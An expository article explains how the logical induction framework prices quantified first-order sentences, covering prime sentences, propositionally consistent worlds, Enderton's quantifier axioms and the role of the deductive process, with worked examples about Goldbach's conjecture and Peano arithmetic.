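# How logical induction assigns probabilities to quantified statements of first-order logic

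## What does it mean to give a quantified sentence a probability?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and refining them as proofs are found. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced it to deal with logical uncertainty, which reasoning alone can remove. For example, someone unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can work it out given enough time and paper, but cannot work out how an unseen coin landed. Many mathematical statements contain quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is". These statements are harder to deal with because a statement about every number covers infinitely many cases, and no one can check them all.

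Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is a universal claim, and its instances are the separate statements about 4 (2+2), 6 (3+3), 8 (3+5) and so on without end. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi (2014), in *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps*, confirmed it for every even number up to 4×10^18. Nobody has found a proof, and a preprint of 4 December 2026, Karazoupis's *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still treats it as a conjecture. A person who knows all this should presumably give it a probability well above one half but below 1, though it is hard to say how far below.

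Passing many checks is weaker evidence for a universal claim than it seems. Mathematicians estimate the number of primes up to x with a formula called li(x), the logarithmic integral. The estimate never falls below the true count up to 10^19, so the claim "li(x) is never too low" has been checked further than Goldbach's conjecture has. But the claim is false, because li(x) provably falls below the true count near 1.4×10^316, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, which cites work by Kuok Fai Chao and Roger Plymen.

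Proofs of related statements can also be evidence for a conjecture. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the proof passed Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Goldbach's conjecture implies the weaker statement because a prime has exactly one prime factor, so the proof ought to count as some evidence for the conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly ask how much Yitang Zhang's 2014 bound on the gaps between primes should have raised anyone's confidence that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

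### Sentences, theories and models

Propositional logic deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". For example, it lets us infer A from "A and B", whatever statements A and B are. First-order logic also represents the structure inside statements. It has the same connectives, along with equality, variables such as x and y, and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). In the Open Logic Project's textbook *First-order Logic*, the language of arithmetic adds symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition, multiplication and "less than".

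A formula such as "x is even" has no truth value until x stands for something. A sentence is a formula with no variable left dangling in this way. "4 is even" is a sentence, and so is Goldbach's conjecture:

∀x ((x is even and x > 2) → ∃p ∃q (p is prime and q is prime and x = p + q))

Here "even" and "prime" abbreviate longer formulas. The probability belongs to the formal sentence, and the English translation beside it can be wrong. Karazoupis showed this by writing a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. It replaced exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero, so the primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every even number from 6 upwards. Lean accepted a proof of this version. A reasoner should give it probability 1, but that shouldn't change the probability the reasoner gives Goldbach's conjecture.

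Whether a first-order sentence is true depends on the structure in which it is interpreted, which consists of a collection of objects and a meaning for each symbol. Suppose the objects are 0, 1 and 2, and P holds only of 1 and 2. Then ∃x P(x) is true in this structure, and ∀x P(x) is false because P does not hold of 0.

Axioms are sentences taken as starting points, and a proof is a finite derivation from them by fixed rules. A theory is a set of axioms and everything that follows from them. The most important theory here is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms about the next number, addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

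A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms are true. A theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all the theory's models, by the soundness and completeness theorems.

The standard model of PA contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain further elements larger than all of these. To show that such a model exists, we can add to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof is finite, so any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms, and those are all true in the standard model if c names a large enough ordinary number. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, so by the completeness theorem it has a model, in which c is larger than every ordinary number.

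Some sentences are true in some models of PA and false in others, so PA neither proves nor refutes them. Logicians call these sentences independent. The classic example is "PA is consistent", which can be written in arithmetic as "no number encodes a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of PA". Kurt Gödel showed that PA cannot prove this sentence unless PA is inconsistent. The models in which the sentence is false contain a nonstandard element that satisfies the definition of such a code but doesn't correspond to any actual proof.

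### Coherence and logical omniscience

Probability theory has a standard answer to the question of what the numbers should look like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the axioms for logical truths and logically incompatible sentences. Relative to a theory such as PA they come to three rules, and a probability that obeys them is coherent:

- Every theorem has probability 1.
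- Every refutable sentence, meaning one whose negation is a theorem, has probability 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, then the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B.

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that a coherent probability is equivalent to a probability distribution over the models of the theory, a result he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman. The probability of a sentence is then the chance that it is true in a model drawn at random from that distribution.

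This is a clean definition, and no real reasoner can live up to it. One might hope to soften it by reserving probability 1 for the obvious theorems, such as 1+1=2, and leaving the hard ones open. The third rule blocks the way out. If A implies B, then A and "not B" are incompatible, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, which means that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Now let φ be any theorem at all, however obscure:

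1. Since φ is a theorem, "1+1=2" implies φ, so Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ).
2. Since Pr(1+1=2) = 1, Pr(φ) = 1 as well.

A coherent reasoner therefore knows every theorem from the start, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, a coherent reasoner is as sure of that as it is that 1+1=2. A person who hasn't done the computation would sensibly give 7 a probability of about one in ten, but that probability is incoherent whatever the digit is.

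Goldbach's conjecture is a universal claim, and PA settles each of its instances by a finite calculation. If the conjecture is true, a coherent reasoner already gives every instance probability 1, and it learns nothing from the computer search up to 4×10^18 or from the theorem about odd numbers of prime factors. If the conjecture is false, the reasoner already gives it probability 0. A value in between is possible only if the conjecture is independent of PA, and that value would not measure what mathematicians usually doubt when they wonder whether Goldbach was right. As Yuan puts it, the uncertainty is about which model of PA is the "true" natural numbers.

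The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the primes and the 2016 paper's first example of an uncertain conjecture, shows the gap between this ideal and ordinary reasoning. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it on 20 November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). The communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, as Faisal reported in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). The news gave people good reason to go from thinking the hypothesis was probably true to accepting it, but a coherent reasoner whose axioms suffice for the proof would already have assigned it probability 1.

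Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), which has a short section on degrees of belief in mathematical theorems. Good's general approach already leaves some room for a limited reasoner. He defines a body of beliefs as reasonable if reasoning brings out no contradiction in it, and proposes to presume it reasonable until a contradiction appears. Ian Hacking went further in 1967 and relaxed the rules themselves, so that an implication constrains a person's probabilities only once that person knows of it. This removes the absurdity, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what the probabilities should be before anyone has proved the implication. Hacking's relaxation alone would allow a probability of either 0.01 or 0.99 for Goldbach's conjecture.

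### Refuting and proving a universal claim

Such a number is hard to choose partly because one counterexample refutes a universal sentence, but no finite number of successful checks proves it, since the sentence covers infinitely many cases. A proof has to come from somewhere else, usually from an argument that handles all the cases at once, as induction does. One example proves a "there is" sentence, but no finite search refutes it.

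The simplest universal sentences, called Π1, have the form "every number passes this check", where the check is mechanical and always finishes. Goldbach's conjecture is Π1, because to check an even number x it is enough to try the primes below x. "PA is consistent" is also Π1. The simplest existential sentences, called Σ1, have the form "some number passes this check", with the same kind of check. The negation of a Π1 sentence is Σ1. Some universal claims are more complex. An example is "for every n there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2", because testing it for even a single n means searching upwards with no obvious place to stop.

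PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, since an example and the calculation that verifies it together make a proof. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence. So if Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, it is true, because if it were false, an ordinary number would be a counterexample and PA would refute the conjecture. However, some true Π1 sentences, such as "PA is consistent", have no proof in PA.

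The same lopsidedness appears in the probabilities. Write U for the universal claim and C_n for the conjunction of its first n instances. U implies C_n, so Pr(U) ≤ Pr(C_n) for every n. The instances put a ceiling on the probability of the universal claim, and they put no floor under it. Raising it takes an update. For someone who does not yet know how the checks will come out, Bayes' theorem gives

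Pr(U | C_n) = Pr(U) / Pr(C_n).

With Pr(U) = 0.5 and Pr(C_n) = 0.8, success in all n checks raises the probability of U to 0.625. The size of the increase depends on how much the reasoner doubted that the checks would succeed. If a reasoner is already 99.9% sure that the next billion cases will pass, a billion more successes barely change the probability of U. Whether that probability should still approach 1 as the number of successful checks goes to infinity is a separate question, and Gaifman's condition is the requirement that it should. The calculation also assumes a reasoner who is coherent about everything except the outcomes of the checks. But each outcome is itself provable or refutable, so a coherent reasoner would already assign it probability 1 or 0.

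### Prices, a prover and traders

The classical defence of coherence is a betting argument by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti: a bookmaker can offer an incoherent reasoner a set of bets that together are certain to lose the reasoner money. But a bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner does not can also guarantee a profit, by paying the reasoner 60 cents for a ticket that is sure to pay a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but restrict who may bet. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence, and that price is the sentence's probability for the day. A separate prover publishes more theorems over time. Traders buy and sell shares at the posted prices, and a share pays 1 dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each trader must work out its strategy for day n within a time limit that grows only as a fixed power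 of n. The prices count as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the prover eventually proves every sentence in a long, easily recognised series. A reasoner that kept pricing those sentences at 50 cents would fail the test, because some trader would spot the series and keep buying. However, a reasoner can pass without knowing every theorem in advance. The market treats Goldbach's conjecture as a single unit, a "prime sentence", with no built-in connection to the statements about 4, 6 and 8, so the prover has to supply any such connection as a theorem.

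## Is the language of logical induction propositional or first-order?

Formally, the language is propositional. The framework requires only sentences joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". The smallest units can be anything, including first-order sentences, so a logical inductor can assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic or set theory. But the framework has no built-in meaning for "for every" and "there is".

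The sentences in logical induction are first-order, and propositional logic is used to work out what a trader's shares could be worth. Descriptions of the language therefore differ but are compatible. The 2016 paper defines a market over a language of propositional logic, while Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write that they use first-order logic in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes prices on "arithmetical sentences".

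### Prime sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues split a first-order sentence at its connectives, stopping wherever they reach a quantifier. The resulting pieces are prime sentences. Some are atomic, such as "1+1=2", which contains no variable. The others are whole sentences that begin with "there is".

"For every x, P(x)" is treated as shorthand for "there is no x such that not P(x)". Goldbach's conjecture is therefore the negation of a prime sentence, "there is an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes", which is the part treated as an unbroken unit. This distinction rarely matters, and calling the conjecture itself a unit is harmless.

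The 2016 paper illustrates the method with this sentence:

((1+1=2) ∧ ∀x (x > 0)) → ∃y ∀z ((7 > 1+1) → (y+z > 2))

It has three prime sentences:

- A is "1+1=2".
- B is "∃x ¬(x > 0)".
- C is "∃y ∀z ((7 > 1+1) → (y+z > 2))".

The whole sentence has the form (A ∧ ¬B) → C. It is false only if A is true and B and C are both false, so it is true in 7 of the 8 assignments of true and false to A, B and C. All three prime sentences are true in the standard model of arithmetic. B is true because 0 is not greater than 0, and C is true because y = 3 satisfies it. But we cannot learn this from truth tables alone, which allow all 8 assignments.

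The formula "7 > 1+1" also occurs in the example. It is a prime sentence with its own price, but it is not one of the units here because it lies inside the quantifiers of C. If "7 > 1+1" were false, the "if" inside C would hold trivially for every y and z, so C would be true. In first-order logic, then, "7 > 1+1" and C cannot both be false. Propositional logic does not rule this out, because it treats C as a single unit with no internal structure.

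LibreTexts' *Rules of Inference*, a page from a textbook by Christopher Leary and Lars Kristiansen, gives essentially the same method, with "for every" as the basic quantifier. The method first replaces each outermost quantified part of a formula with a letter, then does the same for each remaining atomic formula. Two parts get the same letter exactly when they are the same formula.

"∀x P(x)" and "∀y P(y)" have the same meaning, but they get separate propositional letters because they are spelled differently. Two copies of Goldbach's conjecture that differ only in the name of a variable are therefore priced as separate stocks, and no truth table shows that they are equivalent.

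Treating "there is" as basic has a similar side effect. "Not every x has P" and "there is an x without P" reduce to the same unit, so propositional logic already makes them equivalent. But "not every x lacks P" reduces to "∃x ¬¬P(x)", which is a different unit from "∃x P(x)". Propositional logic cannot remove the double negation because it is inside the quantifier.

### Worlds in which "every" does not mean every

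Garrabrant and colleagues define a world as any assignment of true or false to every sentence of the language. They drop logicians' usual requirement that the assignment be consistent, because a limited reasoner cannot immediately tell which assignments are inconsistent.

A world is propositionally consistent if the truth value of every compound sentence follows by the usual truth tables from the values of its prime sentences. Any assignment of true or false to the prime sentences therefore determines exactly one such world.

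Suppose that P is a predicate symbol, so that "P(3)" is atomic. "∀x P(x)" is the negation of the prime sentence "∃x ¬P(x)". That leaves two free choices and four cases:

| ∃x ¬P(x) | P(3) | ∀x P(x) | ∀x P(x) → P(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | **false** |

In the last row, "∀x P(x)" is true and "P(3)" is false. This contradicts the meaning of "every", but it breaks no truth table, so "∀x P(x) ∧ ¬P(3)" is true in that world. Even "3=3" is false in some propositionally consistent worlds, because propositional logic gives equality no built-in meaning either.

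In a first-order structure, the facts about the objects fix the truth value of every quantified sentence. A propositionally consistent world only assigns a truth value to each sentence, so it has no objects for the quantifiers to range over.

Propositional consistency is a condition on worlds, and prices on a given day need not satisfy a similar condition. The definition of a market allows a sentence φ to cost 40 cents while "not not φ" costs 60, though a trader could then buy the first and sell the second. Worlds are used to value the shares that traders hold. On day n, the possible values of a share are its payouts in the propositionally consistent worlds that agree with everything proved so far.

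### Replacing quantifier rules with axioms

Rules of inference, axioms, or both have to rule out the last row of the table. Logic textbooks differ in how much they rely on each.

LibreTexts uses special rules for quantifiers. One of them allows the step from "ψ → φ" to "ψ → ∀x φ", provided that x is not free in ψ, meaning that ψ makes no assumption about x. This matches ordinary mathematical practice, where proving something about x without assuming anything about it proves it for every x. However, the conclusion does not follow from the premise by truth tables, so in a system with such rules, a theorem need not be a propositional consequence of the axioms.

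Garrabrant and colleagues follow a different textbook, Enderton's *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* (2001). Its only rule is modus ponens: from φ and "φ → ψ", infer ψ. The axioms have to do everything else, and they come in six groups:

1. **Tautologies:** every formula that is true in all rows of its truth table.
2. **Instantiation:** ∀x φ(x) → φ(t), where t is a term, such as 3 or 1+1.
3. **Distribution:** ∀x (φ → ψ) → (∀x φ → ∀x ψ).
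4. **Vacuous quantification:** φ → ∀x φ, where x is not free in φ.
5. **Identity:** x = x.
6. **Substitution of equals:** x = y → (φ → φ′), where φ is atomic and φ′ is φ with y in place of x at one or more points.

Putting any number of "for every" quantifiers in front of one of these formulas gives another axiom. Enderton calls the results generalizations.

Instantiation needs a restriction. The sentence ∀x ¬∀y (x = y) means that for every x, not everything equals x, which is true in any structure with at least two objects. Instantiating x with y gives ¬∀y (y = y), which means that not everything equals itself and is false in every structure. The substitution fails because the quantifier ∀y captures the new y. Enderton therefore allows a substitution only if no quantifier captures a variable in the new term. Numerals such as 3 contain no variables, so we can always infer a numerical instance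 from a universal claim.

The generalizations, together with groups 3 and 4, make up for the missing quantifier rule. Suppose we have a proof of φ(x) from premises that assume nothing about x. We can write "∀x" in front of every line. An axiom with "∀x" in front is still an axiom, and group 4 lets us put "∀x" in front of a premise. Where the old proof went from ψ and "ψ → χ" to χ, group 3 lets the new one go from "∀x ψ" and "∀x (ψ → χ)" to "∀x χ". The new proof ends with "∀x φ(x)" and uses modus ponens as its only rule.

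Two adjustments fit this system to a market. The first is to remove free variables. Enderton's proofs may contain formulas that are not sentences, such as "x = x", and it is unclear what a share in one would pay. A market prices sentences, so it needs "∀x (x = x)" instead. Logicians can restrict the whole system to sentences by using only axioms with no free variables. Modus ponens then yields only sentences, and the same sentences remain provable.

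The second adjustment is needed because Enderton takes "for every" as basic and the 2016 paper takes "there is". The axioms must also include the equivalence of "∀x ¬φ" and "¬∃x φ", which connects "∃x P(x)" with its double-negated form. The 2016 paper does not discuss any of this. A footnote mentions only "specialization and distribution", presumably as shorthand for a full set of axioms like Enderton's. Specialization is another name for instantiation.

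With the logical axioms in place, first-order proof reduces to propositional logic. Enderton proves that a theory Γ proves φ exactly when φ is a propositional consequence of Γ together with the logical axioms. The argument is short:

- Suppose that Γ proves φ. Take any truth assignment that makes Γ and the logical axioms true. Whenever it makes φ₁ and "φ₁ → φ₂" true it also makes φ₂ true, so every line of the proof is true under it, including the last.
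- Suppose instead that φ is a propositional consequence. By the compactness theorem for propositional logic, φ already follows from finitely many of the axioms, say α₁ to αₖ. The formula "α₁ → (α₂ → … → (αₖ → φ))" is then a tautology and so belongs to group 1. Applying modus ponens k times gives φ.

An example from LibreTexts shows how this works in practice. If everything is θ, and everything that is θ is also ρ, then everything is ρ:

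(∀x θ ∧ ∀x (θ → ρ)) → ∀x ρ

This sentence is true in every structure. But if K, L and M stand for its three quantified parts, it has the form (K ∧ L) → M, which is not a tautology, because it is false when K and L are true and M is false. The distribution axiom for θ and ρ has the form L → (K → M), which is false in exactly the same case. Every truth assignment that makes the axiom true therefore makes the original sentence true as well, so the sentence follows from the axiom by propositional logic alone.

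The instantiation axiom "∀x P(x) → P(3)" similarly rules out the absurd world in the last row of the earlier table, since that is the only row where the axiom is false.

If a propositionally consistent world makes every logical axiom and every axiom of PA true, no first-order proof can derive a contradiction from the sentences true in that world. Those sentences form a completion of PA, a consistent extension that settles every sentence of the language. In proving the completeness theorem, Enderton starts from an assignment of this kind and builds a structure in which exactly the chosen sentences are true. The worlds that make all the axioms true therefore match the first-order possibilities, so the propositional treatment loses nothing once every axiom is included.

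For each universal claim, Enderton's construction first adds a new name, c, and an axiom that if the claim fails, it fails for c. The ordinary language of arithmetic has no such names, so a surviving world can make "∃x ¬P(x)" true along with P(0), P(1), P(2) and all the other numerical instances. The axioms let us infer the instances from a universal claim, but none lets us infer the universal claim from the infinite list of its instances.

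### Why leave the quantifiers out?

The framework removes the meaning of the quantifiers and restores it through axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that they will not always assume that a theory contains these quantifier axioms. Because the framework does not build them in, its definitions and theorems also apply to theories without them. For example, they apply to a language that consists only of letters b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each of which is true or false. In the 2017 version, Garrabrant and colleagues add letters of this kind to the language to show how a logical inductor predicts a sequence of bits.

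Requiring only propositional consistency also keeps an important test computable. For a finite list of sentences, a truth table shows whether a given assignment to them is propositionally consistent with a finite set of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that this is about all a reasoner can check. First-order logic has no comparable test, because Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a first-order sentence is true in every structure. No program could therefore run a market that had to discard every world with a first-order contradiction on the first day.

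The drawback of this is that early probabilities don't yet reflect some very easy logic. There are infinitely many instantiation axioms, but the prover can publish only finitely many sentences by any given day. So on every day, some worlds remain in which a universal claim is true and one of its instances is false.

### Sentences about computations

Many claims that interest users of logical induction do not look quantified. For example, "f(3) < g(3)" compares the outputs of two programs, f and g, on the input 3. But the language of arithmetic has no symbol for an arbitrary program, so to talk about f we need a formula γ_f(n, v) meaning "f produces the output v on input n".

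Garrabrant and colleagues require that the theory can represent every computable function whose computation always finishes. This means that for each such f there is a formula γ_f for which

y = f(n) if and only if Γ proves ∀v (γ_f(n, v) ↔ v = y).

They then treat "f(3) < g(3)" as an abbreviation of

∀x ∀y ((γ_f(3, x) ∧ γ_g(3, y)) → x < y).

If f squares its input and g cubes it, the formulas are simple, and the sentence is "for every x and y, if x = 3·3 and y = 3·3·3, then x < y". For a longer program, γ_f has to describe a complete run of the computation, coded as a number, so it contains further quantifiers.

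The theory's proof that there is exactly one output matters because, if no number satisfied γ_f(3, x), the "if" would never apply, and both "f(3) < g(3)" and "g(3) < f(3)" would be vacuously true.

The same treatment applies to the 87,653rd digit of π. "The digit is a 7" becomes "for every x, if x is the 87,653rd digit of π, then x = 7", so a question that a machine can settle by a finite calculation is written as a universal claim. "The digit is an 8" becomes another universal claim, built on a different prime sentence, and both claims are true in some propositionally consistent worlds. Excluding those worlds requires a theorem that the digit has only one value, because truth tables alone do not exclude them.

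Quantifiers also appear inside the instances of universal claims. The instance of Goldbach's conjecture for 28 breaks up into "28 is even", "28 > 2" and "there are primes p and q such that 28 = p + q". Although all three units are easy to verify, the first and third begin with a quantifier, because "28 is even" abbreviates "there is a k such that k + k = 28".

In this notation, writing "f(3) > 4" requires the definition of f but not its value, so the sentence can be short even if computing f(3) would take a million years. A trader with little computing time can therefore still bet on the result of a very long computation. A program also computes the market's own prices, so "the price of φ on day n is above 50 cents" is another sentence of arithmetic. This lets a logical inductor have probabilities about its own probabilities without any special symbol for belief. Garrabrant and colleagues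 contrast this feature with work in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief.

A richer language can hide the quantifiers. The 2017 version assumes terms that stand for computations. If "f(3)" and "g(3)" are terms, "f(3) < g(3)" is an atomic sentence with no quantifier. The usual language of PA has no such terms for most functions, so one would have to add symbols for them and axioms that define those symbols. This changes very little for the propositional layer. In either notation, "f(3) < g(3)" is a single prime sentence, and only theorems connect it to what f and g compute.

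## What does the separate prover do, and why is it separate?

The prover supplies the theorems that connect a quantified sentence to other sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call it a deductive process and define it as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. D_n is the prover's list on day n. Each set contains the one before, so the prover can add sentences but never remove them.

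Garrabrant and colleagues call this a "rather barren notion" of deduction. The definition contains nothing about proofs, rules or axioms, and any program that keeps printing sentences satisfies it. In the intended use, someone chooses a theory Γ and the program prints theorems of Γ. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database.

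Only the propositionally consistent worlds that agree with D_n count when a trader's shares are valued on day n. As the list D_n grows, it permanently rules out worlds.

### When is a prover complete?

A prover is Γ-complete if its output, taken over all days, rules out exactly the worlds that Γ rules out. Write D_∞ for all the sentences that ever appear on the list, and PC(X) for the set of propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in X is true. The condition is then

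PC(D_∞) = PC(Γ),

where Γ includes the logical axioms as well as the axioms of, say, arithmetic.

A prover fails this test if it lists too little, so that it never rules out some world that Γ excludes, or if it lists too much. For example, a prover for PA that printed "PA is consistent" would rule out worlds that PA allows, since PA does not prove that sentence.

A Γ-complete prover rules out each impossible world on some day, when it first lists a sentence that is false in that world. But for PA, there is no day by which it has ruled out all of them. If there were, we could find out whether PA proves a given sentence by running a truth table on that day's list, and no algorithm can do this for every sentence.

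The standard example in the 2016 paper is the prover for which D_n is the set of all theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters. This fits the definition. A finite alphabet gives only finitely many strings of at most n characters, so a program can check them all and keep the last line of each valid proof. A proof short enough for day n is also short enough for day n+1, so every theorem in D_n is also in D_{n+1}. The program is impractical to run, because an alphabet of 50 symbols already gives about 10^17 strings of ten characters.

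In the footnote mentioned earlier, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the prover's output must include the logical axioms. The standard prover meets this requirement because each logical axiom is a one-line proof of itself, so it appears in the output on the day that matches its length.

This also means that a universal claim becomes connected to its instances gradually. PA writes the number 3 as SSS0, where S means "the next number after". With a million written this way, the axiom "if P holds of every number, then P holds of a million" has more than a million characters, so it cannot appear before day one million.

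The footnote matters more for other provers, such as the database of machine-checked proofs. Taken literally, that database would probably not be PA-complete, because people submit results that interest them. Nobody submits "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then 28 is the sum of two primes". To make the database complete, someone would have to add a program that prints all such trivial statements.

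### Three sentences and eight worlds

For example, let P(x) be "if x is prime, then 2^x − 1 is prime". P(3) is true because 2³ − 1 = 7, but P(11) is false because 2¹¹ − 1 = 2047 = 23 × 89. The universal claim U, "for every x, P(x)", is therefore false. The market has to use the prover's list to move its probability for U toward 0.

Truth tables alone allow all eight combinations of true and false for U, P(3) and P(11). Each combination stands for infinitely many worlds that differ on other sentences, but we can treat it as one world when considering only these three. Suppose the prover then publishes four sentences in this order: "U → P(3)", "U → P(11)", "P(3)" and "¬P(11)".

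| U | P(3) | P(11) | Sentence that removes the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | ¬P(11) |
| true | true | false | U → P(11) |
| true | false | true | U → P(3) |
| true | false | false | U → P(3) |
| false | true | true | ¬P(11) |
| false | true | false | none |
| false | false | true | P(3) |
| false | false | false | P(3) |

The two instantiation axioms remove three worlds and leave five: the one in which all three sentences are true and the four in which U is false. The proof of P(3) removes two more. The refutation of P(11) then leaves only one world, in which U is false.

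The prover printed an axiom, "U → P(11)", and a fact about the number 2047, "¬P(11)". It never printed "¬U", which follows from those two sentences by a truth table. The order in which they were printed doesn't change the final result. But if "¬P(11)" had come out long before "U → P(11)", U would have stayed true in some of the remaining worlds in the meantime, even though the prover had already refuted an instance of it.

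Adding a sentence to the list can also change the value of a trader's holdings without settling any of the sentences the trader owns shares in. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, where PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. For instance, φ could be "every number fails to encode a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of PA", and ψ could be "some number encodes such a proof". One of them must be true because of what the quantifiers mean. Truth tables still allow both to be false, because the double negation described earlier makes the two sentences reduce to different prime sentences.

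The trader has spent 5 dollars and could at first lose all of it. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one set of 10 shares pays out in each remaining world, so the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, although the prover never settles which set pays. Even if the trader could work this out from the start, its profit would not count as certain until the prover listed "φ or ψ".

### What it takes to prove a universal claim

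Now suppose that P is a different property, one that every number has. Even the infinite list P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on does not rule out worlds in which U is false. The instantiation axioms do not rule them out either, because each sentence "U → P(k)" is automatically true when U is false.

Only a proof of U removes these worlds. The prover can publish U itself, or it can publish other sentences from which U follows by truth table. A proof by induction is a good example. Let S be the sentence "for every x, if P(x) then P(x+1)". One of the axioms of PA is

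(P(0) ∧ S) → U.

P(0), S and U also have eight combinations of truth values. The induction axiom removes the one in which P(0) and S are true and U is false. A proof of P(0) leaves three combinations, and a proof of S then leaves only one, in which U is true.

This still leaves S to be proved. S is a universal claim like U, so checking single cases, such as that P(5) leads to P(6), does not prove it. A proof of S has to start from sentences that are already about every number, such as the PA axiom "for every x, x + 0 = x", or from logical axioms that begin with "for every". The distribution axioms then carry the quantifier from premises to conclusion. So the propositional layer never derives a universal claim from its instances, and the claim becomes certain only through listed sentences that contain it as a unit.

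### What if the quantifier axioms are missing?

If the prover in the earlier example with the number 2047 never publishes the two instantiation axioms or anything else about U, "P(3)" still reduces the eight worlds to four, and "¬P(11)" reduces the four to two. U is true in one of these two worlds and false in the other, so it is as open as it was at the start, even though the prover has published a counterexample to it.

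Nothing then connects U to any P(k), so "for every" has no meaning and U might as well be an arbitrary letter added to the language. The market could price U at 90 cents and P(11) at zero forever. A trader who sold U and bought P(11) would be right about the mathematics, but the trader's possible losses would still have no limit, because U stays true in some of the remaining worlds.

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if we number all the prime sentences of first-order logic and attach a prover for PA to the market, the prover's output amounts to a series of statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true" and "number 8517 is false". The quantifier axioms are more statements of this kind. They give "for every" its meaning by restricting which prime sentences can be true together, and the market receives nothing else from the prover.

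### What the prover need not do

The prover doesn't have to be fast. Traders have to produce each day's strategy within a time limit, but the definition sets no time limit for the prover, and a "day" is only a step in the sequence. A prover can still be PA-complete if it publishes one new sentence and then repeats the same list for a thousand days.

The prover also doesn't have to list every theorem. Γ-completeness is a condition on worlds, and two very different lists can rule out the same worlds. A program that prints only the axioms of PA and the logical axioms is PA-complete. By Enderton's result described earlier, every theorem of PA follows from finitely many of these axioms by truth table. On the day the last of them appears, the theorem is true in every remaining world, even if nobody has written down a proof of it. Such a program proves nothing, so "prover" is a slightly misleading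 name. The consequences are found by truth table instead, and the tables become enormous.

In the short 2017 version, Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the distinction by assuming that Γ is the set of all sentences the prover ever publishes.

The prover does not have to use first-order logic. Garrabrant and colleagues note that with a prover for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the same algorithm would develop accurate beliefs about sets. The framework needs only some atoms that can be true or false, a language for combining them with "and", "or" and "not", and a program that makes assertions about them over time. The atoms could be the bits in a webcam image, in which case the market would learn to predict the video. It could also handle mathematics and the webcam together, with some atoms reserved for each.

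The framework requires that a program can produce the prover's list of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any theory whose axioms a program can recognise. This result covers PA, ZFC and the formal systems behind modern proof checkers, but not the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, because no program can list exactly those.

The prover should also be consistent. If its list ever contains a contradiction, no worlds remain from that day on. A trader can exploit a market only if the possible values of its holdings rise without limit, and without worlds there are no further values to consider. So no trader can exploit any market, and every market passes the test, whatever its prices. The 2016 paper therefore assumes that the theory is consistent when it derives the properties of logical inductors.

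The market can only be as reliable as the theory behind its prover, and even a consistent theory can have a false axiom. For example, if PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". A prover for this enlarged theory would leave only worlds where the false sentence is true, so each share in that sentence would be worth a dollar.

### Why not build first-order logic into the market?

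The market's algorithm has to examine the remaining worlds every day, which is why it needs the list and can't just count only worlds that obey first-order logic and the axioms of PA from the first day.

In Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, each trader has a budget, and the algorithm scales down any trade that could make the trader lose more than that budget. This requires calculating the lowest value that the trader's holdings could have in any remaining world. The calculation always finishes, because the trader has traded only finitely many sentences, and they have finitely many combinations of truth values. For each combination, the algorithm tries every assignment of truth values to the prime sentences involved, to see whether one produces that combination and makes everything in D_n true. This can be slow, since 30 prime sentences already have about a billion assignments.

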